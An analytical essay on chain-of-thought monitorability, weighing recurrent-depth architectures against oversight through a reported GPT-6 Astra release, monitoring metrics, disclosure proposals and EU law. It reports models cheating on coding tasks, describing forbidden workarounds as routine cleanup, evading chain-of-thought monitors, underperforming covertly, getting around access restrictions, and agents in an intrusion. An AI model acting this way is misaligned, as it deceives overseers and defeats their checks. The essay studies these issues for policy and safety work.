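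The benefit to the developer of an undamaged model is less clear. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of CoTs with at least one step that demonstrably changed the probability of the final answer. In GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, this share rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error. The gains were more convincing in a model with 7 billion parameters, where a monitor had to predict from part of the CoT whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 points on three tests, and the CoTs became slightly shorter. But the table of those results contains no measure of general ability, so the best evidence of little capability loss and the best evidence of a benefit come from different models.

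A coding experiment shows how a developer could lose capability by trying to maximize the monitorability score. Anwar and colleagues started with a small model that cheated on most programming tasks and seldom mentioned it in its chain of thought. Only 11% of its programs worked. After the full training, 49% worked, and a monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating while wrongly flagging 4% of the other programs. When the researchers left out the penalty, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 20% of the other programs, but only 21% of the programs worked.

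Multiplying these rates gives a g-mean² of about 0.36 with the penalty and 0.44 without it. A developer that looked only at monitorability would choose the recipe without the penalty and get fewer than half as many working programs. The researchers repeated each recipe only three to five times, and the results varied a good deal between runs.

The experiment also shows that an alternative design can behave differently from the original, as well as being easier to monitor. Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less often, on 27% of the tasks after training compared with 86% before. A developer might welcome that change, but would have to report it separately from any improvement in the monitor's ability to detect the remaining cheating.

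Other researchers have also found that readable reasoning and capability need not conflict. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how a model rewarded only for its outputs may learn to make its CoT look safe as well. In the paper's experiments, two changes to the training procedure improved both monitorability and task performance. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three further training methods, which generally raised monitorability scores by amounts that varied with the method and the monitor. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer contexts in reinforcement learning may reduce the gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

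How much capability an overseeable design loses therefore depends heavily on how hard the developer works on it. An alternative that has had no training for monitorability will probably look worse than it needs to, like the neglected interpretable models that Rudin described. Post-training is also far cheaper than pretraining a new model, so a developer would find it hard to argue that training for monitorability was impractical. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the benefits would survive further training or a model that was actively trying to avoid detection.

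### What latent reasoning adds

The comparison also depends on what a developer gains by letting a model reason internally. The most discussed design is recurrent depth, which uses some layers repeatedly for each token. Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

The size of the gain depends on what the comparison holds equal. Suppose a recurrent model has 20 layers and passes the text through all of them three times. It has as many parameters as an ordinary 20-layer model but does about as much computing per token as a 60-layer one. If it beats the 20-layer model, the developer has saved the memory that a larger model would need. The recurrent model would also have to beat the 60-layer model to show that recurrence makes better use of computing. A comparison at equal computing also has to count the tokens of written reasoning, since a recurrent model may do more work per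 token but need fewer tokens.

*Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) compares looped and standard versions of Qwen 4, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. In a controlled re-test, general accuracy was 82.6% for the looped version and 82.0% for the standard one, which Titus calls a tie. But on structured planning and bug-fixing tasks, the looped model reached the same accuracy with half the reasoning tokens. It also finished about 9% faster overall and halved the memory needed to keep track of earlier text.

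This is one enthusiast's experiment on one model, and adding loops to a finished model may achieve less than training with them from the start. If the result held more widely, keeping the standard architecture would barely lower test scores and would mainly increase the developer's computing bill. The shorter CoT would also give a monitor half as much text to read. That could mean that the model had stopped writing down some of its useful reasoning, or only that it had stopped producing unnecessary text. For short CoTs in general, Raschka favours the harmless explanation that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Telling these possibilities apart would require a monitorability test, because accuracy and speed measurements cannot do so.

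More ambitious designs have even less evidence behind them. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a model that carries its internal state forward from each token to the next, so that a chain of hidden computation can grow as long as the text. Zhang writes that its reasoning gains, hardware efficiency and behaviour under large-scale reinforcement learning "remain to be established". A developer that adopted this design now would give up readable reasoning for a benefit that Zhang has not yet demonstrated.

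### The missing comparison

Anwar and colleagues measured accuracy, reasoning length and monitorability on a model with about 120 billion parameters, which makes their compression experiment the best available template for a report. However, it tests a change in training, and the model is much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. OpenAI's experiment on model size covers a wider range of computing power, but the announcement gives neither the models' parameter counts nor the size of the tax.

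None of these experiments measures what matters most for architecture, which is how much capability a developer would give up by choosing a more overseeable design. Measuring that would require training two models with the same data, computing and tuning, one recurrent and one not, and testing both for capability and monitorability. A developer could start with small pairs and check whether the differences grew or shrank with size. The tests would also need to go beyond exam questions and short programs, because monitoring matters most when an agent works alone for hours. Anwar and colleagues list multi-step agent tasks as future work, since sampling and scoring many alternative continuations of a long task takes a lot of computation.

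A matched pair would also help settle a dispute over why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater capability and denies that recurrent depth was responsible.

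## GPT-6 Astra: what OpenAI disclosed about a less monitorable model

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. According to the article, the technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make the thinking of Astra and similar models less visible. The article did not treat this as necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried that developers would push the technique much further. The same day, OpenAI promised in a blog post that the new model would come with "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", as Gizmodo noted.

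Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted by Hashim, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt inferred from the article that the amount of hidden reasoning was limited, so Astra would still depend on its CoT to some extent. He mainly feared that once a company had recurrence working, it could add more of it until the model did nearly all its reasoning where nobody could read it. Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' CoTs to work out what happened.

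Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the article appeared. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race to build unmonitorable models. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both put their names to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues on preserving readable reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) used this connection in a headline.

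Depth here means the number of successive steps a model can compute before it has to write something down, which researchers also call opaque serial depth. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (an invented number), a model within a factor of two could pass each token through 50 to 200 layers in succession. An ordinary 200-layer model would qualify, and so would a 50-layer model that ran its whole stack four times. Pachocki's figure is therefore reassuring about the total amount of hidden step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of that depth came from recurrence or how Astra compares with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was at the bottom of the range and Astra at the top, Astra would be four times as deep.

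The reply calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but then wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, though he feared it could lead gradually to many more loops. Others still wanted details, but when Hashim asked for some, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

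### What the system card disclosed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among its seven most important points, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements. Only months earlier, OpenAI had described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

OpenAI tested monitors on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, varying what the monitors could read, and scored the monitors with the g-mean² measure. A monitor that read only the chain of thought (CoT) scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most CoT lengths, as did a monitor that read everything, including the model's actions and outputs. A monitor that read only actions and outputs scored higher on Astra.

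CoT monitorability fell mostly because Astra wrote less. Its CoTs were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared CoTs of equal length, the gap between the two models narrowed as the CoTs got longer. At the same medium effort setting, the gap was stark because Astra used far fewer tokens. Both comparisons are accurate, but the one at equal effort is closer to what a customer gets. A developer that published only the equal-length comparison would make the loss look smaller than it would be for most users.

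In two tests, one of them about destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote a long CoT, so length does not fully explain the difference. Something in its surroundings had influenced its answers, but in its CoT Astra gave a reason that looked independent of that influence. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording more ambiguous and less legible, but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

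Part of the improvement in monitoring by actions alone is real. In two tests, Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better only because it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding a leak, and some of the remaining difference came from the monitor misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects monitors to catch many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. Such monitors are much less useful against a model that underperforms on purpose, because deliberate and genuine failures can involve the same actions.

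The largest change was in no-CoT capability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the difficulty, measured in working time, of maths competition problems that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. Astra could have recalled the answers to any problems that appeared in its training data instead of working them out. OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra could do far more without a CoT, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

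The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. It concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra did so and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its CoT. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI gave the models a trivia question and told them to think about something else. The older models still reasoned about the question, while Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The institute measured 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its own version of the test.

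OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and hide it. The model could sometimes evade monitors that read only its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions were much better at catching sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model to be better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more likely to respect the limits people set. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relied on reading the CoT. If it was a little under half as likely to detect a violation by Astra as one by Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. Other evidence for better alignment doesn't have this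 weakness. For example, in a test of whether models respect warnings and access restrictions, Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%.

### The comparison OpenAI did not publish

All these results compare Astra with older models. OpenAI does not mention recurrence in the system card, so it gives no figure for what recurrence added to Astra's performance and no results for an Astra built without it. The closest thing to a comparison within one generation came on 22 September, when OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model trained on the same types of data. The table shows which figures OpenAI has published and which are missing. HealthBench Professional tests clinical tasks, and SEC-Bench Pro tests finding flaws in software.

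| Model | Controllability (750–1,250 tokens) | HealthBench Professional | SEC-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 60.5 | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% | 60.8 | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 64.7 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra without recurrent depth | not published | not published | not published |

Comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol, a weaker and lower-priced model, cannot fill the last row. OpenAI does not state whether Sol uses recurrence. If it does, the comparison reveals nothing about recurrence. If it doesn't, the comparison still mixes the effect of recurrence with the effects of the models' other differences.

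A capability-cost report would have given the number of points Astra loses without recurrence, or the factor by which recurrence reduces the computing needed for the same performance. The factor would probably be more informative, because the commercial appeal of recurrence is that it makes a cheaper model perform better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model's abilities to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so readers cannot tell whether recurrence saved OpenAI 5% of its computing or half.

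The choice of test would have mattered a great deal. Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. An Astra without recurrence might score nearly as well on both, and it would then appear to have lost no capability because the tests were too easy to show a difference. OpenAI also suspects that contamination inflated the ExploitBench result. On a version with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, the model succeeded 31.5% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for a difference between the two architectures to show.

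The report would also have to include the computing used for monitoring. OpenAI now runs a monitor over all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, except in one interface where the model cannot reason and use tools together. It describes the computing this requires as significant. If a less readable model needs more monitoring to reach the same level of safety, the extra monitoring uses some of the computing that recurrence saves, though neither amount is public.

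### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's staff attribute Astra's lower monitorability mainly to its greater intelligence, not its architecture. Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI and had spent weeks on the question, also doubted that training aimed directly at the CoT was responsible. His team had found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability over a few generations of models.

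*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, gives three causes, none of them architectural. Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, they increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text it trains and text it tries to leave alone. This last cause depends as much on how OpenAI trains its models as on how intelligent they are.

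Greater intelligence probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The rise in no-CoT capability from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between one model and its successor is very large, even allowing for some contamination. OpenAI had found earlier that reinforcement learning made a model less able to control its CoT. In Astra it had the opposite effect, so something else had probably changed too. GPT-6 Sol is about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at clinical tasks and worse at finding software flaws, yet it controls its CoT more often. Two tests are weak evidence of general ability, but the pattern fits a change in training or architecture better than a simple rise in intelligence.

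OpenAI's denial about architecture is also narrow, because it covers only controllability. OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in controllability are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". It doesn't say this about no-CoT capability. The November study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that some architectural changes do increase no-CoT capability. Since controllability and no-CoT capability have risen together, recurrence might have raised controllability indirectly, by increasing no-CoT capability. Whether OpenAI meant to rule that out depends on what it meant by "differentially".

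Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI changed the pretraining, the reinforcement learning, the alignment training and the architecture between the two. Looking back over several generations doesn't help much either, since each new model was both more capable and differently trained. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to vary one thing at a time. Here are invented no-CoT time horizons for four small models that differ only in architecture and training:

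| Architecture | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Recurrent depth | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |

The horizon grew sixfold, from 2 minutes for the old standard model to 12 for the new recurrent one, but those two figures alone don't show what caused the growth. The other two figures help separate the effects of training and recurrence. New training triples the horizon of a standard model, from 2 minutes to 6. Recurrence raises the horizon from 2 minutes to 3 under the old training and from 6 to 12 under the new, so the two changes reinforce each other. For a company deciding whether to release the recurrent version, the relevant comparison is 6 minutes against 12, because nobody proposes to go back to the old training.

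If the right-hand column read 11 and 12 minutes instead, OpenAI would be correct that architecture hardly matters, because giving up recurrence would gain almost no monitorability. Reporting that result would have addressed much of the alarm in September. The result would still be worrying, because a developer can remove a harmful architectural change from its next model, but if intelligence itself makes models harder to monitor, no choice of architecture will restore the lost monitorability.

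OpenAI probably compared small recurrent and standard models before using recurrence in its largest one, as developers usually do with a new architecture. If so, it already has much of the evidence on capability and would mainly need to run its monitorability tests on the same models.

### Whether readable reasoning is worth paying for

Some people at OpenAI doubted that readable reasoning deserved so much effort. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. Any strategy built on keeping it legible would eventually fail, in his view, and coordinating the whole industry around something so brittle was a poor way to pursue safety. He admired the work that had gone into protecting it and thought it had been worthwhile, but wanted efforts to make models understandable to go far beyond the CoT. (He also objected to press reports that reveal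 technical methods, because they help rivals to copy them.)

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a useful tool should not be broken early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a replacement. Greenblatt did not expect the possible replacements, which try to read a model's internal numbers directly, to work well within a year. He thought they might overtake CoT monitoring by then, but only because CoT monitoring would have lost nearly all its value.

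Achiam is probably right about the long run, and OpenAI's own researchers expect CoT monitoring to weaken as models improve. But his argument doesn't show that a developer should abandon readable reasoning now. That depends on how long it will remain useful and what a developer would have to give up to keep it. Using 5% more computing might be justified for one more year of being able to investigate incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but doubling the computing bill would be much harder to justify. Achiam and Shavit argued about whether the sacrifice was worthwhile, but neither cited an estimate of its size.

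Pachocki is more concerned than his first reply suggested. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported his assurance that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. A few days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing", although it had mainly relied on such monitoring to check whether alignment holds up in new situations. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

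Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had joined OpenAI, called the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" false and complained that people were settling complicated technical questions on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to arguing online about a listed company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. He wanted legislation under which independent experts would examine developers' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Pachocki's essay similarly called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

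Auditors with access to OpenAI's systems could have settled some of the September dispute in a day by confirming Astra's depth, counting its loops and comparing both with GPT-5.6 Sol. But financial auditors check records that a company already keeps, while comparing the capabilities of two architectures requires training both. Independent assessment of the kind Ball describes would therefore also need a rule that requires developers to run that comparison or gives assessors the computing power to run it themselves.

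### The promised limit

OpenAI made one commitment about the future in the system card, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not state the limit but promised to explain more "in the coming months". Pachocki did not give a number for the limit in *An Alien Mind* either, though he wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

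The exception could matter as much as the limit, because OpenAI wants to develop other ways of monitoring models, such as reading their internal activity or training them to confess to misconduct, and might accept a less readable CoT if one of them works. That trade could be sensible, but outsiders could judge it only if OpenAI published the new method's results on the same tests.

OpenAI would also have to choose what to measure. With Astra, monitoring by CoT got worse while monitoring by actions got better, so a limit would have registered a decline only if it applied to CoT monitoring. Even that limit could miss most of the change if OpenAI compared CoTs of equal length, because the main difference was that Astra wrote shorter ones.

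## What developers have been asked to report since 2025, and what the law requires

In July 2025, Korbak, Pachocki and dozens of other researchers asked developers to help build standard tests of CoT monitorability, to publish the results in system cards for as long as the tests had safety value, and to take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. OpenAI did much of this fourteen months later, when it published its monitorability tests for Astra.

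Korbak and colleagues give milder advice on less overseeable designs. Developers "might consider" whether to go ahead with an architecture that has no monitorable CoT, and then document the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. A company that used such a model only internally would not be asked to document anything. Because the advice doesn't specify what to document, one sentence saying that the company had considered the matter would be enough, although an honest account of the decision could hardly leave out what the architecture gained.

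Korbak and colleagues also suggest that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training could return to an earlier saved copy, called a checkpoint. The loss in capability would be easy to measure because both versions already exist. In an invented example, the final version scores 71% on software tasks and a monitor catches 55% of its misbehaviour, while a checkpoint from two weeks earlier scores 68% and the monitor catches 75%. Going back would lower the software score by three points and let the monitor catch 20 more of every 100 attempts at misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues don't ask developers to publish this comparison, and their firm request covers only the monitorability of the chosen model.

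Delaney and colleagues repeat that request in their 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They also want governments to prepare ways to verify compliance with future rules, and outside researchers to work on monitoring next-generation architectures in case developers abandon the present ones. They recommend all three steps whatever the size of the monitorability tax. That was reasonable when nobody knew the size, but none of the steps would reveal it. They also argue that the choice between a voluntary agreement, a law and a treaty depends on how large the tax is.

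In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned similar ideas into industry norms. Under these norms, developers should publish monitorability results in model cards "as appropriate" and, all else equal, should prefer architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning until researchers can learn as much by other means. But all else is seldom equal, since developers consider latent reasoning because they expect a better or cheaper model. The norm on architectures therefore gives little guidance in the case it was written for.

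In the Forum's one example involving capability, a developer might turn down a change that would make its model slightly more capable but its CoT much less legible. To follow that advice, the developer has to measure how much capability it would give up. But the Forum asks it to publish only the monitorability results, and accepts that other considerations may override several of the Forum's recommendations.

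### Four indicators, then five

Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest tried to make the request more precise in a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought and to report four indicators of its quality and usefulness. In the November revision, Davies and Bearman count access as a fifth indicator and also ask for relevant details of the architecture.

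For readability, they want an average score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which an AI grader assigns after calibration against human ratings. Google DeepMind already reports this. Faithfulness is harder to measure, because a CoT can mislead in at least three ways. The model may be justifying an answer it had already settled on, using the text as scaffolding for a computation the words don't describe, or hiding information in its choice of words. Davies and Bearman therefore ask for a set of tests:

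- adding a hint and checking whether the CoT acknowledges its influence;
- altering the CoT and checking whether the answers get worse;
- paraphrasing the CoT and checking whether the model can still use it.

No leading developer reports the full set of indicators. The requested faithfulness scores would cover the model before and after post-training, making faithfulness the only indicator that compares two versions of a model. A large drop would suggest that a different training recipe could have kept the reasoning more faithful, but it would not show how much less capable the model would have been.

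The benefit of access to the CoT is also measured by a comparison, between a monitor that can read the CoT and one that sees only actions. In an invented example, if a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the CoT, access adds 25 percentage points. OpenAI first included such a comparison in a standard release with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Davies and Bearman write that developers should reconsider the priority they give to preserving the CoT if this benefit shrinks. The indicator therefore helps to show how much capability it would be worth giving up to preserve the CoT, while a capability-cost figure would show how much a developer would have to give up.

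Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One criterion was how realistic it was to expect developers to adopt the disclosure, given its commercial sensitivity and existing practice. A figure for the capability lost to a more overseeable design would have scored badly on that criterion, since developers don't publish it and rivals could learn from it what an architecture is worth. It would also take more work than the disclosures Davies and Bearman propose, which they present as fairly easy additions to existing system cards that would constrain only what developers report. A developer without a suitable alternative design to test would have to build one.

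They also chose not to prescribe particular tests, so that developers can adopt better ones and have less room to game a fixed set. Their audit already shows the drawback. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report how well their monitors perform, but they use different tasks, conditions and metrics, so readers cannot rank the companies. A capability-cost figure would reduce this problem because it compares two designs from one developer, provided the developer runs the same tests on both.

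### What Redwood Research asks for

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research went further than any of the earlier proposals by asking about architectures as well as models. It wants companies to publish three kinds of information:

- verified facts about how far their architectures allow reasoning, or communication between models, that never appears as text;
- evidence about the monitorability of their strongest models and how it varies with architecture and training method;
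- a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning.

The reports would cover every near-frontier model, which Redwood defines as any general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A report in October 2026 would have included an unreleased prototype if it matched the best model available to the public in April. The request by Korbak and colleagues would leave out such a prototype, because it asks for documentation only once a model is deployed. But developers often test a new architecture on small models first, and those fall below Redwood's threshold. A company would have to volunteer the results as evidence about its larger models.

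Outside experts would check whether the company had described its evidence accurately, run their own experiments and publish their findings, with redactions to protect intellectual property. Redwood suggests a review about every six months, and possibly another whenever a new method significantly increases how much hidden reasoning a near-frontier model can do. At the 2026 pace of releases, a company could release several models between two regular reviews, so the additional reviews may be more useful than the regular ones.

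The policy document would explain which architectures the company regards as risky, and what evidence would persuade it that one of them was harmless. Redwood would like companies to add how much they invest in these architectures, for example as a rough share of research computing and a number of researchers. The document would also set out how the company plans to trade performance against monitorability in its research. A company could write that it would accept up to 10% more computing to keep a readable CoT. Outsiders could hold it to that promise only if they also knew the computing factor of the design it had rejected.

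### Counting hidden steps

Redwood proposes using opaque serial depth to compare architectures without revealing them in full. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives an exact definition of this measure, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. The paper breaks the computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen in parallel count as one step, because the measure concerns how long a train of reasoning can get, not how much work the model does in total.

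In symbols, the opaque serial depth is

max over readable points u of depth(u),

where depth(u) is the number of steps on the longest path to u from the readable points before it. Since there are many ways to arrange the same computation, the definition takes the arrangement with the shortest longest path. It excludes arrangements of enormous size. Otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow.

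Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input and one output. Each of the four units in its first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function. The units work at the same time, so the layer takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output takes 3 steps, because it needs a multiplication (1 step) and another sum of four numbers (2 steps). The right-hand column below extends their example to a looped network that runs the second hidden layer three times.

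| Part of the network | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 2 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Opaque serial depth | 9 | 17 |

The looped network has no additional weights, but it can carry out a chain of steps almost twice as long before it produces anything readable. Each readable token that a language model writes ends one such chain and starts another.

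For an ordinary Transformer, the depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D),

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the number of values the model holds for each token. Running every layer three times roughly triples the result. Making the model bigger has less effect than one might expect. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B but only 2.6 times the depth, at 11,662 steps against 4,490. (Both are upper bounds, because finding the shortest arrangement is usually impractical.) Latent reasoning has a far larger effect. If a model replaced 1,000 readable tokens with 1,000 unreadable internal states, its depth would rise about a thousandfold. A memory that the model could keep rewriting in unreadable form would remove the limit altogether.

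The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that, with 48 steps, the model is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if people can read them. A company free to choose between these assumptions could report very different depths for the same model.

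Redwood has tried to fix the rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Its standard restarts the count only at points rooted in natural language, and those points keep that status through all the normal kinds of post-training, including reinforcement learning. This makes the count more predictable, but the measure would not detect when reinforcement learning had turned a CoT into private jargon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more cautious and expect heavy training on reasoning tasks to weaken the case for treating a CoT as readable. A company that reports depth therefore still has to report how legible the text is.

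Google DeepMind's open-source program calculates depth in a few seconds, though it overestimates by about 28% compared with calculation by hand. The program needs only the architecture, so a developer could publish the depth of an alternative design without training it. To make the figures comparable between companies, Redwood suggests stating each as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated in the same way. Pachocki made a similar comparison in saying that OpenAI's models were within a factor of two of GPT-4, but outsiders cannot calculate GPT-4's depth.

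The count doesn't show whether a model uses the depth it has. A deep model may write out more of its reasoning than a shallow one does. The count also doesn't measure how much more capable the deeper design is.

### How close Redwood comes to a capability-cost figure

Redwood's other measure comes closer, comparing no-CoT capability with overall capability. Redwood suggests scoring both on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number. The company would estimate how much a change in architecture or training raises each score, and outside experts would verify whether the change raised no-CoT capability disproportionately, judged against the historical relationship between the two. Before testing, the company would have to fine-tune its models on the no-CoT tasks so that the scores reflected their actual ability.

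As an example with invented figures, suppose the scores for overall and no-CoT capability have risen by about the same amount in past generations. A company then finds that recurrent depth adds 2 points to the overall score and 8 to the no-CoT score. The no-CoT gain is four times what the trend would predict, which is a reason to worry about the design.

If the company measured both versions with the same amount of computing, the 2 points are also the capability it would lose by keeping the standard architecture. Redwood asks for the comparison as evidence about hidden reasoning, but a company that made it would also have calculated this loss.

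A company could satisfy much of Redwood's request by publishing only a ratio, which would hide how much capability it would lose by giving up a change. A change that adds 0.5 points overall and 2 points without a CoT has the same four-to-one ratio as one that adds 2 and 8 points, but giving it up would sacrifice only a quarter as much capability. Publishing both numbers would reveal the loss at no extra expense. Redwood also doesn't specify that the designs being compared should receive equal computing or equal tuning effort, and someone would have to convert a figure in index points into a computing factor before a manager or regulator could compare it with money or delay.

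### Accountability after an incident

These are all requests, which developers can ignore. In a November 2026 Lawfare article, Winter and O'Keefe make a legal case for going further. They argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. In describing the Hugging Face intrusion, they refer to a "conspiracy" by OpenAI's agents. In law, that word implies an agreement and an intention.

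LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* appears alongside related work on whether prosecutors could apply the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to break-ins by AI agents. Courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility, and an investigator would have trouble establishing either from a list of network connections. An agent's written plan would be useful evidence of intent, and possibly of corporate responsibility if it showed what the developer's monitors had a chance to notice. Present law does little to secure such evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify how to investigate them or what evidence to keep. Even a strict duty to keep records would achieve little if the model had never written down its reasoning.

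Taken literally, the principle that developers must never sacrifice scrutability for capability makes it unnecessary to measure how much capability a more scrutable design would lose, because no gain would be large enough to justify the opaque design. Lawmakers rarely adopt so strict a rule. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would probably want to know how much less capable a more readable design would have been, and a developer that had never compared the two would have no good answer.

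### The EU's model report

European rules come closest to covering the question. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them a recognised way to show they comply. Companies that sign the code send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Constantin writes that this turns the monitorability reporting that researchers asked for in 2025 into a regulatory filing.

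The report describes the model, its risks and the company's reasons for releasing it. According to LawAI, the code calls for evaluation results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. The company must also tell the AI Office about new architectures that materially improve capability or efficiency, and about anything that affects how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought that has become less legible.

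A developer that had adopted recurrent depth might therefore have to describe the architecture and the loss of legibility in the same document. The code does not require the developer to state how an otherwise identical model without recurrence would have performed.

The AI Office could still demand a comparison with a safer design, since the Act allows the Commission to request further information it needs to assess compliance. It could argue that it cannot judge whether a company has done enough to reduce a risk without knowing how much less capable the safer design would have been. The company could reply that the Act regulates the model the company sells, not one it decided against building. The AI Office would have the stronger case if the company had already run the comparison, because it would be asking for an existing result instead of ordering new research.

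That result might come from a model the Act doesn't clearly cover. LawAI explains that the Act applies to models that companies have put on the EU market, but that it is uncertain whether it also covers models still in development or used only internally. Those include the small prototypes and rejected designs that would show a developer how much capability a more overseeable design loses.

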